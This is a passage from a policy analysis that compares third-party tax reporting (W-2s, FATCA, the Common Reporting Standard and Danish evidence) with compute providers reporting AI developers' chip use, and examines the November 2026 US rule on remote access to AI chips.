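| Amazon and OpenAI | About $138 billion | Investor of $50 billion in 2026 |

An employer and a worker who agree to underreport the worker's wage both save tax. A compute provider saves nothing directly by understating a customer's chip-hours, so it has less to gain than the employer. It might still understate them to keep the customer or to protect the value of any shares it holds in the customer.

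How much a provider risks by annoying a customer depends on the contract. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic must pay its minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the chips, and it can end the agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A truthful report required by law would hardly count as a breach. These three providers could therefore report on Anthropic without risking the minimum payments, although they might worry about the next contract.

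SpaceX is more exposed to losing a customer, because Anthropic can leave its SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027. By then, Anthropic expects to be paying about $3.1 billion a month. Smaller providers may depend even more on a few customers. CoreWeave earned 65 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 from two companies, which Epoch AI believes were Microsoft and OpenAI.

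If every provider had to report, however, a customer could not avoid being reported by switching providers. It would have to build its own data centers or move to a country without the rule. If the law exempted some providers, they could attract customers who wanted to avoid being reported.

The value of a provider's shares in the developer is a more serious concern. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $74.2 billion on paper in early 2026. Ordinary reporting duties would barely affect that value. Amazon's holding is limited to 12 percent unless Amazon waives the limit, and a 12 percent owner would bear $600,000 of the $5 million cost to Anthropic in the earlier example. But if a report from Amazon exposed a false statement by Anthropic, and the scandal reduced Anthropic's value by 1 percent, Amazon would lose more than $700 million on paper. The provider therefore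 has the most reason to stay quiet when the developer has lied, which is when the regulator most needs the report.

Competition has the opposite effect, because Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop models that compete with Anthropic's and might not mind if a regulator looked at Anthropic more closely. But Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its computing needs and use this in their own plans. A reporting rule should not add to what they learn. For example, asking providers to judge what a customer was training would give them a reason to study a rival's work.

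### Why a false report would be hard to sustain

A large provider that wanted to understate a customer's chip-hours would have to contradict its own invoices. The customer has copies of them, and would like to be billed for fewer hours while the provider would like to bill for more. Auditors examine the provider's revenue and the customer's costs, both of which include these transactions. Many people in billing, operations and finance would also see the true figure, and in the model of wage collusion each of them adds to the risk of exposure.

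Outsiders can already compare some of these records. SpaceX's prospectus for its share sale put Anthropic's payments at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, as Verdict reported. Anthropic's prospectus, five months later, gave a higher figure, $3.1 billion, apparently because the companies had signed further deals since. Securities law punishes false statements in such documents, so each company had a strong reason to describe the contract accurately.

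These safeguards protect financial figures better than compute figures, because financial auditors check money, which can be a poor measure of compute use. A developer with a minimum payment may be billed the same amount for a busy month as for a quiet one. Amazon can also recover some of its older loans to Anthropic by deducting them from what it owes Anthropic under other agreements, so a payment between the two may not reflect any chip use. A report should therefore give chip-hours from the provider's usage logs instead of dollars.

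Financial statements don't include utilization or the size of each job, and only a few engineers may know these figures. A provider that wanted to help its customer could report chip-hours accurately but misstate utilization and job size, which matter most for very large customers.

### What each remedy would reveal

A regulator could try to replace a missing third party or make a dependent one more reliable. The table summarizes the main options.

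| Remedy | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report internal use like a customer's | Chip-hours and job sizes at companies that supply themselves | Errors that the lab and the data center staff share |
| Outside auditors | How a developer divided its chips between training and other work | Runs that the company removed from its logs |
| Penalties on providers | Nothing new, but existing reports would be more accurate | Training without an outside provider |
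| Whistleblower protection | Hidden runs and false descriptions of a run's purpose | Anything that no employee is willing to report |
| Landlords' and utilities' records | Undeclared sites, and how much power each site uses | Which models the chips trained |
| Chip sellers' records | Who bought how many chips | How the buyer used them |

Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to avoid reporting rules by describing its computing as internal. Their definition of a compute provider includes companies, such as Meta, that mainly supply themselves. Under such a rule, Google's data center staff would report on DeepMind in the same way as on Anthropic. Google would still be reporting on itself, but the data center staff and DeepMind would prepare separate accounts, so both would have to cooperate to falsify a figure.

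Google's internal accounts would also be limited by the number of chips it has. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that Google was running the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about 1.1 million of them served cloud work unrelated to DeepMind. If a regulator could confirm both numbers, it would know that DeepMind used at most 2.3 million. That limit is almost one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's actual use, because it includes chips used for advertising and other products. The calculation would catch a large understatement only if Google also had to report how many chips those products used.

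Auditors could examine that remainder by comparing the chips' power use with the logs from the company's job-scheduling software, which normally show which team ran what. These logs also matter for developers that rent compute. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among chips from several suppliers, so it may be the only company with a complete record of a project that used more than one supplier.

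In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how they divide their compute between uses and that governments set up confidential ways to report it. They consider the tracking relatively easy. They want to learn how far AI is automating AI research, but a regulator could use the same breakdown to check a developer's account of its chip-hours. They suggest that governments might collect the data as industry-wide totals, which would protect trade secrets but wouldn't let a regulator check an individual developer's statement.

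Penalties would help most with providers that fear losing a customer. Suppose SpaceX makes a 20 percent profit on $3.1 billion a month and thinks that an honest report would raise the chance of losing a year of that business by 1 percentage point. An honest report would cost it about $74 million on average. If a false report had an even chance of discovery, the fine would have to be about $150 million to outweigh that cost. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have allowed a fine that large for a big training run, but California's vetoed bill would not have. When a developer supplies its own compute, a penalty on the provider is another penalty on the developer.

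Whistleblowers are the most likely source of information about a job's purpose, because employees know both why the company ran it and how large it was. A law that protected only the developer's staff would leave out the provider's engineers, who might be the only other people to notice that a report gave the wrong size for a job.

Power records are good evidence of how much capacity a developer has. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 based on power figures OpenAI had published, and 1.64 million based on press reports of its spending on cloud computing. For the end of 2024, however, the estimate from spending was about 30 percent higher than the one from power. Anthropic's figures are less consistent. It reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI in 2025, yet OpenAI estimated in a memo that Anthropic had about three quarters as much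 power at the end of the year. Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or grown rapidly late in the year, or OpenAI's estimate of its competitor may have been wrong.

A utility's records could help find a large undeclared data center, unless the site generated its own power, but they could not show whether a particular model had crossed a threshold. At about 1.45 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server, the 70 million chip-hours of a 10^26 run would use roughly 100 gigawatt-hours, and a 1-gigawatt site can use that much on other work in a little over four days.

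Only a few companies sell AI chips in large numbers, so a regulator could collect their records cheaply. Some of the records would be out of date, because chips can take up to six months to go from sale to operation and buyers can resell them. Some of these companies also have a financial interest in the developers. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), and Broadcom both leases equipment to Anthropic and helps finance the rent. But Nvidia and Broadcom want investors to see all of their sales, so they are unlikely to hide a large one.

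## Bank reports on foreign accounts

A tax authority can audit and fine a domestic bank that fails to report a customer's interest, but not a foreign one. For decades wealthy people used this gap to hide money in tax havens, places with low taxes and strict bank secrecy. The Danish random audits largely missed that money. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) reports that offshore financial wealth equals about 7 percent of world GDP and that its owners once failed to declare more than 90 percent of it.

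Since 2010 governments have obtained reports from foreign banks in two ways. The United States threatens the banks with a tax if they don't report, and most other countries with large financial centers exchange data from their banks. Both schemes seem to have reduced evasion, but the reports are less reliable than domestic ones, and some of the money has moved to where they don't cover it.

### A threat and an exchange

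Before these schemes, a tax authority could ask another country about a taxpayer's account only if it already had grounds for suspicion, which are hard to find when the account is secret.

The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 requires foreign financial institutions to report their American customers' accounts each year, generally those holding more than $50,000. If an institution refuses, anyone in the United States who pays it interest, dividends or similar income must withhold 30 percent. Unlike withholding on wages, this penalizes the third party for not reporting. A Swiss bank that refused to report and received $10 million a year from American securities would lose $3 million of it.

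Privacy laws in many countries prevented banks from complying, so the United States negotiated agreements with 113 governments (TIGTA, *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance*, 2022). Under 99 of them, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS. Under the other 14, banks report directly to the IRS. Almost all financial institutions agreed to take part. Few other countries have a financial market large enough to make such a threat work.

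Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2014, each country makes its banks identify customers who live abroad and report their balances, interest, dividends and sales of assets. The country then sends the data once a year to the countries where those customers live, and receives data about its own residents in return. Most countries, including Switzerland, sent their first reports in 2018. By 2025, 125 tax administrations were taking part, but the United States was not.

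Under the standard, a bank's own government must ensure that the bank's reports are accurate, but another government collects the tax. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* that the bank's government therefore has little reason to be strict. They cite an OECD review that found 36 percent of 101 jurisdictions wholly or partly noncompliant.

### Early evidence from investments and deposits

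Lisa De Simone, Rebecca Lester and Kevin Markle tested whether FATCA reduced round-tripping, a practice Andrews (2019) explains in *Good News and Bad News on Tax Evasion*. For example, an American moves money to a bank in Panama, and a foreign investment company uses it to buy US shares. The shares appear to belong to a foreigner, and the American does not declare the profit. If FATCA discouraged this, investment from tax havens into US securities should have fallen.

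Investment from tax havens into the United States fell by an estimated $7.8 billion to $15.3 billion after FATCA took effect. *Tax Evasion and Information Production* (2023) gives the range as 10.9 to 21.2 percent. Investment from havens into all countries fell by at least $56 billion, so Americans may also have withdrawn money invested elsewhere.

*Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) compares foreign-owned bank deposits in tax havens with those in other countries from 2014 to 2017. It finds that the Common Reporting Standard reduced the haven deposits by 11.5 percent. The data end before Switzerland and most other countries had sent any reports, so the estimate covers only the earliest reactions. It also leaves out shares and bonds.

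Neither study could follow individual owners. When money leaves a haven, the owner may have started to declare it, moved it to a country outside the scheme or bought something that banks do not report. Only declaring it necessarily raises tax revenue.

### Money that Danes declared

Boas and colleagues could follow individual account owners because the Danish tax authority gave them about 650,000 foreign bank reports a year. They linked these reports to tax returns, wealth records and bank transfers.

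The study first measured how much money people brought home by comparing two kinds of transfers to Danes from tax havens. Some came from the recipients' own accounts, and the rest came from other people's accounts, as payment for wages or fees, for example. The new reports gave nobody a reason to change the second kind. Both kinds moved in parallel from 2005 to 2012. After the G20 group of large economies endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150 percent relative to the others. Almost all of the increase came from the richest 1 percent.

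The recipients' reported wealth in Denmark rose by the amount they brought back, but their declared foreign wealth did not fall, so they had evidently not declared the money before. Three years later, they were paying an extra 2.2 kroner a year in tax for every 100 kroner they had brought back.

Much of this money returned between 2013 and 2015, before Denmark had received any reports under the standard, so the prospect of a report was enough to bring it back.

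Other Danes left their money abroad and began to declare it. The number of people declaring foreign financial income rose from about 15,000 in 2015 to almost 50,000 in 2020. The jump came in 2016 for people with accounts in countries that started reporting for that year, and in 2017 for those with accounts in countries that started a year later. This timing makes it very likely that the reports caused the increase. But most of the new declarations were small, and Boas and colleagues found no clear break among people who declared more than 100,000 kroner (about $16,000) of foreign income.

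The table shows their estimate of what had happened by 2019 to wealth that Danes would otherwise have hidden in foreign accounts under their own names.

| Outcome | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners brought it home | 13.2 | 44% |
| Owners left it abroad and declared it | 6.0 | 20% |
| Owners did not declare it, but audits could find it | 3.6 | 12% |
| Still hidden | 7.3 | 24% |
| Total | 30.1 | 100% |

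Audits had already corrected about 30 percent of the third row. Adding this to the first two rows gives a total reduction of 67 percent, which Boas and colleagues round to 70. Given statistical uncertainty, the reduction could be anywhere from 56 to 95 percent. The table excludes money that people hold through companies, which makes up nearly half of the Danish household wealth in the reports. The evidence on that money is more limited but suggests a similar improvement.

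The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, has popularized the estimate that hidden offshore wealth fell by a factor of three, but that figure comes from the same Danish research and so isn't separate confirmation. In the Observatory's review of the standard, Parrinello warns that the fall may be smaller in countries less able to use the data. Boas and colleagues cite newer studies in France, South Africa and Colombia that also found large improvements.

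### Money that moved outside the schemes

Casi and colleagues found that the United States became an attractive place for foreign deposits after other countries adopted the standard. The United States requires foreign banks to report on Americans, but it has not adopted the standard, which would require its own banks to report fully on foreigners. Under some FATCA agreements, the IRS does send partner governments certain information about their residents' American accounts. An increase in deposits also does not prove that the owners were evading tax.

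People can also change their citizenship and leave their money where it is. Some countries sell citizenship, a few for as little as $100,000, and a bank that is shown the new passport may send its report to the wrong government. Parrinello cites a study by Dominika Langenmayr and Lennard Zyska, who found that deposits in tax havens from countries that sell citizenship rose by about 50 percent after the sales began. Americans owe US tax even if they live abroad, but those who give up their citizenship generally owe none on later foreign income. The number who gave it up rose from fewer than 1,000 in 2009 to more than 4,000 in 2015. Doing so is legal, and some probably had reasons other than tax.

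Other owners bought assets that the schemes leave out. The Common Reporting Standard covers bank accounts, securities and some insurance, but not houses, gold or art. Researchers at the Observatory traced about 9 percent of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 to British real estate, a total of roughly $45 billion.

The American evidence is less direct. De Simone, Lester and Markle found that after 2012 house prices were about 4.2 percent higher in countries that let foreigners buy freely than in countries that restricted them, but not all foreign buyers were American. They also studied the Geneva Freeport, a warehouse where owners can trade goods without anyone telling the IRS. They found that the weight of art and antiquities there grew faster than in comparable parts of Switzerland, but weight is a crude measure because a small painting can be worth more than a large statue.

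No study measures all three outcomes on one scale, but in Denmark declaring the money seems to have been much more common than moving it elsewhere. If Danes had put a great deal of hidden money into foreign houses before the reports began, the table would omit it and the total of 30.1 billion kroner would look too small. Boas and colleagues checked the total against an estimate for 2007 that does not use bank reports. Projected forward to 2019, that estimate is 27.2 billion kroner, which is less than the table's total.

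Governments are now closing some of these gaps. By January 2026, 76 countries had agreed to share data on crypto-assets, under rules that make exchanges and wallet providers report their users' identities, balances and transactions. These rules could cover many of the foreign exchanges that Danish cryptocurrency investors had moved to. Another 26 commitments cover real estate, but under these, governments will share only information they already have. Governments have not yet started sharing the crypto data, so nobody can say how well the system works.

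### Errors and missing reports in Denmark

Danes declare income reported by foreign banks much less accurately than income reported by domestic banks. In 2019 foreign institutions reported 540 million kroner of Danes' interest and dividends, and Boas and colleagues estimate that the owners left at least 87 million kroner, or 16 percent, off their tax returns. That is far above the 0.23 percent for domestic third-party-reported income and close to the 17.1 percent for self-reported income, although compliance on offshore income had been far worse before foreign banks began reporting it.

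Some Danes may not yet have known in 2019 that the tax authority had the data. The reports are also hard to use. Denmark does not print foreign figures on people's tax returns, partly because it often can't work out the tax from them. If a bank in Luxembourg reports a dividend from a Dutch company, the Netherlands may already have taxed the dividend. Of the dividends in the reports, 81 percent came from a different country than the report did.

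To find out how often a mismatch meant evasion, the authority audited 543 people, most of them chosen at random, who had declared at least 5,000 kroner less than their banks had reported. Boas and colleagues estimate that 78 percent of all people with such a mismatch had underreported. Among the 100 with the largest mismatches, only about 45 percent had. Large mismatches were often due to bank errors, such as a wrong amount or currency, or a report on someone who no longer lived in Denmark. If the authority had automatically sent bills for the largest mismatches, it would have been wrong about half the time.

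Some reports never arrive. Boas and colleagues identified 20,383 people who had sent money to or from their own account in a particular foreign country in both 2019 and 2020, and who must therefore have had an account there at the end of 2019. The authority could link only 48 percent of them to a report from that country. Part of the shortfall was due to poor matching, since it could link only 68 percent of all reports on individuals to a taxpayer. If the banks had reported everyone, about 68 percent of this group should have had a match, so

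share with no report = (68 − 48) ÷ 68 = about 30%

The missing accounts held only about 17 percent of the group's foreign wealth, so they seem to have been smaller than average. Banks did better in countries that use bank data to fill in residents' tax returns, perhaps because those banks were used to reporting.

The party that reports on an account is also not always independent of the account's owner. Parrinello describes leaked records from an Isle of Man bank whose customers from participating countries held most of their wealth through funds, trust companies and other intermediaries. The standard let the bank leave the reporting of 81 percent of that wealth to those intermediaries. Some clients controlled their intermediaries and so were in effect reporting on themselves.

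### American reports without usable taxpayer numbers

The IRS had more trouble than Denmark linking reports to people. In *Despite Spending Nearly $380 Million, the Internal Revenue Service Is Still Not Prepared* (2018), TIGTA found that of 8.8 million new FATCA reports, more than 4.3 million had no taxpayer number or an invalid one, such as nine zeros. The IRS's software did not treat nine zeros as an error until 2018.

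Over the next few years, banks entered taxpayer identification numbers more often but not more accurately. In its 2022 audit, TIGTA counted 34.2 million reports for tax years 2016 to 2019, of which 44 percent had a valid number. From 2016 to 2019, the share with no number fell from 9 to 1 percent, while the share with an invalid number rose from 46 to 52 percent. The IRS had contributed to the problem by giving many banks until 2020 to obtain numbers for existing customers. The IRS also could not give TIGTA accurate account balances, because the reports contained currency and decimal-point errors.

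Taxpayers must report large foreign holdings themselves on Form 8938, which could have provided another way to match the records. But the form's box for the bank's identification number was optional, and fewer than 3 percent of the forms had a valid number.

The IRS has done little even with the reports it can match. Its software flagged 1,609 people as having very large foreign accounts but no Form 8938 on file for tax years 2019 to 2021, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act Nonfilers* (2026). Staff dropped 447 because of data problems and found that 757 had declared their accounts on another form, which left 405 who appeared to have broken the rules.

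Their accounts supposedly held $6.2 trillion, but three taxpayers' accounts made up nearly $6 trillion of this. The figures for those three are almost certainly errors, since a preliminary IRS analysis put all the foreign assets in its 2017 reports at $3.7 trillion.

The IRS examined 12 of the 405 people and found that five of them owed a total of $39.7 million in additional tax, an average of about $8 million. It sent letters to another 241 people, and 34 of them amended their returns, adding $1.4 million in tax. Most of the letters did not require an answer. The IRS did not impose the $10,000 penalty for failing to file on anyone it had not examined, although officials agreed that it could have.

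The IRS replied that it needs to consider the facts of each case before imposing a penalty, and blamed the small number of examinations on a lack of staff. It also regards FATCA as a source of data for the whole agency, so the results of one campaign may understate the law's value. But TIGTA found that the agency could not supply figures to support this. By 2024 the IRS had spent almost $683 million on FATCA without measuring how much tax the law had brought in. Boas and colleagues estimate that foreign reports in Denmark raised at least 7.7 times as much extra revenue as they cost the tax authority and the banks.

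## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

The threat that made foreign banks report on Americans worked because the banks needed access to American financial markets. Foreign data centers need American chips, and since November 19, 2026, the United States has used that dependence to control whom they serve. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a license if it knows its chips will serve a data center that gives more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (about 758 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule gives BIS some power over foreign compute providers, but BIS mostly receives license applications, which a tax authority would have nothing to match against.

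### What needs a license

Until November 2026, US export rules covered the sale of chips but not their rental. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since 2023 a Chinese company that wanted its own data center in Japan had needed a license for the chips, a requirement BIS repeated in May 2026. But a Japanese operator could buy the same chips without a license and rent them to that company.

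The new rule covers this second arrangement, whichever foreign country the data center is in. It applies to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on that list, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, provided the supplier finds out who owns the subsidiary.

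The duty depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. As under BIS's 2024 proposal, a supplier can't protect itself by ignoring warning signs. Chip exporters and data centers must also investigate their customers, including any indirect owners from the listed countries. But a supplier that investigates properly and is still deceived has no reason to apply for a license, so BIS receives nothing. By contrast, an employer has to file a W-2 for every worker.

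According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule still applies to chips after their first sale. If a Japanese operator rents 600 H100s to a Chinese company and later wants to rent it 800, the operator must first get a license, even though no chip has moved and even if it bought the chips secondhand. Export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this one doesn't, so it still covers chips built into foreign servers.

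Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions", which means they may be unable to buy more chips.

One of the rule's two exclusions removes the license requirement for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for users of a social media app. This is the only part of the rule that depends on what the customer does with the chips, and it may be hard to enforce. A Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model. The operator might notice a change in power use or network traffic, but would otherwise have to take the customer's word.

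The second exclusion concerns Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Sending advanced chips to any of the five now requires a license, unless the buyer has American headquarters or an American parent and the exporter files certain reports. This is the part of the rule most like third-party reporting, because a seller tells the government about a buyer. But the reports cover deliveries to American-owned companies, presumably the buyers that worry BIS least. The reports could still help BIS keep track of where chips are, as a chip registry would.

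### How much computing the threshold allows

Total processing performance (TPP) combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold of 12,000,000 is 758.3 times that, so 758 H100s fall just below it and 759 exceed it. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which lowers the limit to 333 chips.

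The H100 is faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, but its TPP hardly changes because the formula multiplies the speed by 8 instead of 16. TPP therefore avoids the difficulty that number formats create when a provider estimates FLOP.

TPP measures how fast a customer can compute, whereas the EU and California thresholds concern the total that goes into one model. The two can be connected by assuming a period of use. If a customer runs 758 H100s for a year at 40 percent utilization,

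758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds = about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is slightly less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, which the customer would cross about three weeks into the second year. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilization, the customer would cross it in a little over six months. The absence of a license is therefore only weak evidence that a model is below the EU's threshold. It is stronger evidence that a model is below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, because the same chips would need more than ten years to reach it with 16-bit numbers.

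BIS set the limit low compared with earlier rules. The 2023 executive order's threshold for computing clusters was about 130 times higher. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let each buyer receive chips with a combined TPP of 26,900,000 a year without a license (Faegre Drinker, 2025), or about 1,700 H100s. The Diffusion Rule limited yearly shipments, however, while the new rule limits what a customer can use at one time. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a customer at the new limit would pay about $13 million a year, a small amount for a company that trains large models.

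It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers from the listed countries together. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to computing for "companies" from those countries, while Wiley describes it as applying to computing for "an entity". BIS uses both the plural and the singular in its introduction to the rule. A data center that rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms needs a license if BIS adds the firms' use together, but not if it counts each firm separately.

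### Splitting a rental across sites

A customer can legally avoid the November rule by renting 758 chips instead of 759. The obvious next step is to rent 750 chips in each of several places. By contrast, a developer that has already done a large training run can get below a training-compute threshold only by misstating what it did.

BIS anticipated this, and the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites whose operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. For a single training run, this is a fairly strong safeguard, because the connections that sites would need to train one model together also make them count as one.

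The safeguard is weaker for other work. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 750 H100s at each of five unlinked sites. At 40 percent utilization, the 3,750 chips could perform about 4.7 × 10^25 operations in a year. Training a model at one site for a year could use at most about a fifth of that total, but the developer could still gain a good deal by using the rest for experiments, running finished models or producing training data.

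The developer might also connect the sites itself, by renting from two unrelated operators and linking the servers with its own software. Each operator will see heavy traffic leaving the building but may not know that the customer has another 750 chips elsewhere. In that case, neither has the knowledge that triggers the license requirement. BIS could find the link by combining the two operators' records, but an operator that believes the rental is below the threshold does not have to apply for a license, which would disclose the customer.

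Legal advice may encourage even operators who don't want to evade the rule to split their computing. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites check whether BIS would treat the sites as linked, and consider keeping the computing for customers from the listed countries separate.

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed warnings at 50 and 80 percent of a threshold, which would be 379 and 607 H100s under the November rule. If operators had to notify BIS at 379, the developer with five sites would appear in five notices under the same name. It could respond by renting fewer than 379 chips at each of ten sites, but it would then need ten contracts and ten separate systems, and the extra trouble would discourage splitting.

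### Lists of remote users under the January rule

Ten months earlier, BIS had already begun to ask about remote users, in a rule that loosened controls on China. Under that rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), BIS decides case by case whether to allow exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. It had previously presumed it would refuse them.

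An exporter that wants this treatment must give BIS a list of the customers who will use the chips over a network, if they are in any of eight countries or have a parent company there. The countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The exporter gets the names from the chip buyer, or from anyone else in the transaction who knows them. It must also describe to BIS how the buyer checks its customers' identities. Buyers that rent out the chips must agree not to transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS gives permission.

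These lists name a compute provider's customers, so they are closer to an information return than anything in the November rule's license test. They have two weaknesses as a check. The exporter names intended users before the chips have shipped, so the actual users may differ. The information also originally comes from the chip buyer, which would hurt its chances of getting the license by naming a customer that BIS distrusts.

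The rule is much stricter about the independence of chip testing. Before each shipment, an American laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm their performance. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in any party to the deal or benefit from the export beyond its fee. Few of the compute providers that might report on OpenAI or Anthropic would meet that standard. But the laboratory can only confirm how fast a chip is, which is easy to establish. The rule relies on the parties to the sale for the harder question of who uses it.

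### What BIS could compare

The table sets these duties beside a W-2 and the reports on foreign customers that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never adopted.

| Duty | Who informs the government | Content | Statement to match it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-2 | Employer | Wages paid during the year | The worker's tax return |
| 2024 proposal | US compute provider | The customer, its training run and estimated operations | Usually none |
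| January 2026 rule | Chip exporter | Intended remote users in listed countries | None |
| November 2026 rule | Supplier or data center operator | A request to supply capacity above the threshold | None |

The last column shows the main difference from taxation. A Chinese developer doesn't have to tell BIS how much computing power it rents or what it trains, so BIS has no statement to check against the provider's information. BIS also has little need for such a statement, because it is trying to prevent certain companies from getting the computing power at all. For that, it needs to know who they are and how many chips they can use. The provisioning audits that Avellar and Grunewald proposed would suit this kind of limit on access.

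A Chinese developer may have filed a statement with the European Commission, which must be notified of large models offered in the EU. If BIS shared its license records, the Commission could check whether a developer that had filed nothing had access to enough rented chips to cross the notification threshold. The records would show only the maximum rented computing power the developer could have used, and they would omit chips in China.

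The November rule also doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, because it controls exports. The 2024 proposal would have partly covered this gap. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A regulator would need to cover both American and foreign providers to track a customer that can choose where to rent.

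### Pressure on foreign operators

BIS can't easily search or fine a data center operator in another country, but it can stop the operator from getting more chips by putting it on the Entity List, a list of foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on their own chip purchases.

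Chip suppliers had started to apply pressure themselves. A week before BIS released the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a 51 percent non-Chinese quota. If the quota applies to capacity, a partner with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the government's limit.

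Companies responded quickly to the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Banks reportedly suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published their article, counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). These reports suggest operators take the threat seriously, though some of the business may return once companies obtain licenses.

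The pressure is greater on an operator that wants to expand every year than on one that has filled its building and expects to run the same chips for five years. The latter may also be able to buy chips illegally. Downing put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million.

The United States could end up knowing less about Chinese training even if foreign operators comply fully with the rule. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run their finished models abroad, much as some depositors moved money to countries outside the bank-reporting schemes. Data center operators in China would be far less likely than those in Malaysia to answer an American regulator's questions.

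### Objections and replies

Operators that relied on BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 have reason to object to the rule. Morrison Foerster writes that it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Those assertions could also discourage disclosure, because an operator that applies for a license before February reveals that it has been serving a Chinese customer and may fear that BIS will treat that service as a violation. A promise not to punish past rentals might help, much as tax amnesties led some Scandinavians to disclose hidden wealth.

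Companies also had no chance to comment before the rule took effect, but they can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as the main subjects to raise. Both are reasonable concerns, since an operator can't tell whether it needs a license until it knows which customers and buildings to count.

Supporters regard the rule as overdue. BIS calls it a logical extension of existing controls, because a ban on selling chips to a company achieves little if the company can rent them elsewhere. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule will help protect America's lead in AI.

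People disagree more broadly about whether such controls help China in the long run. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others argue that the controls push China to make its own chips, and that the United States thereby gives up the influence it gets from China's dependence on American ones. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how many times more AI computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030.

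| US policy | If China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese firms renting from US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on China's chip production, strict enforcement preserves a larger lead in either column. If strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly, the lead is 5 times under both policies, and the controls have gained nothing by 2030. On these estimates, the effect Huang describes could cancel the benefit of the controls but would not make them harmful. The strict scenario also assumes that the government stops chip smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses, so the November rule would account for only part of the difference between the two policies.

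### BIS's capacity to check

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was still working out how Chinese developers legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. Routine reports from providers would have given BIS this information. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule it now has to enforce.

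The number of sites will strain BIS. Its 2024 reporting proposal would have covered at most about 15 companies. Far more data centers have at least 759 H100s, and BIS has to worry about any of them that might have a Chinese customer. An operator that doesn't apply may have no such customer, be below the threshold, be relying on the recommender exclusion or be breaking the law, and BIS can't tell which without investigating.

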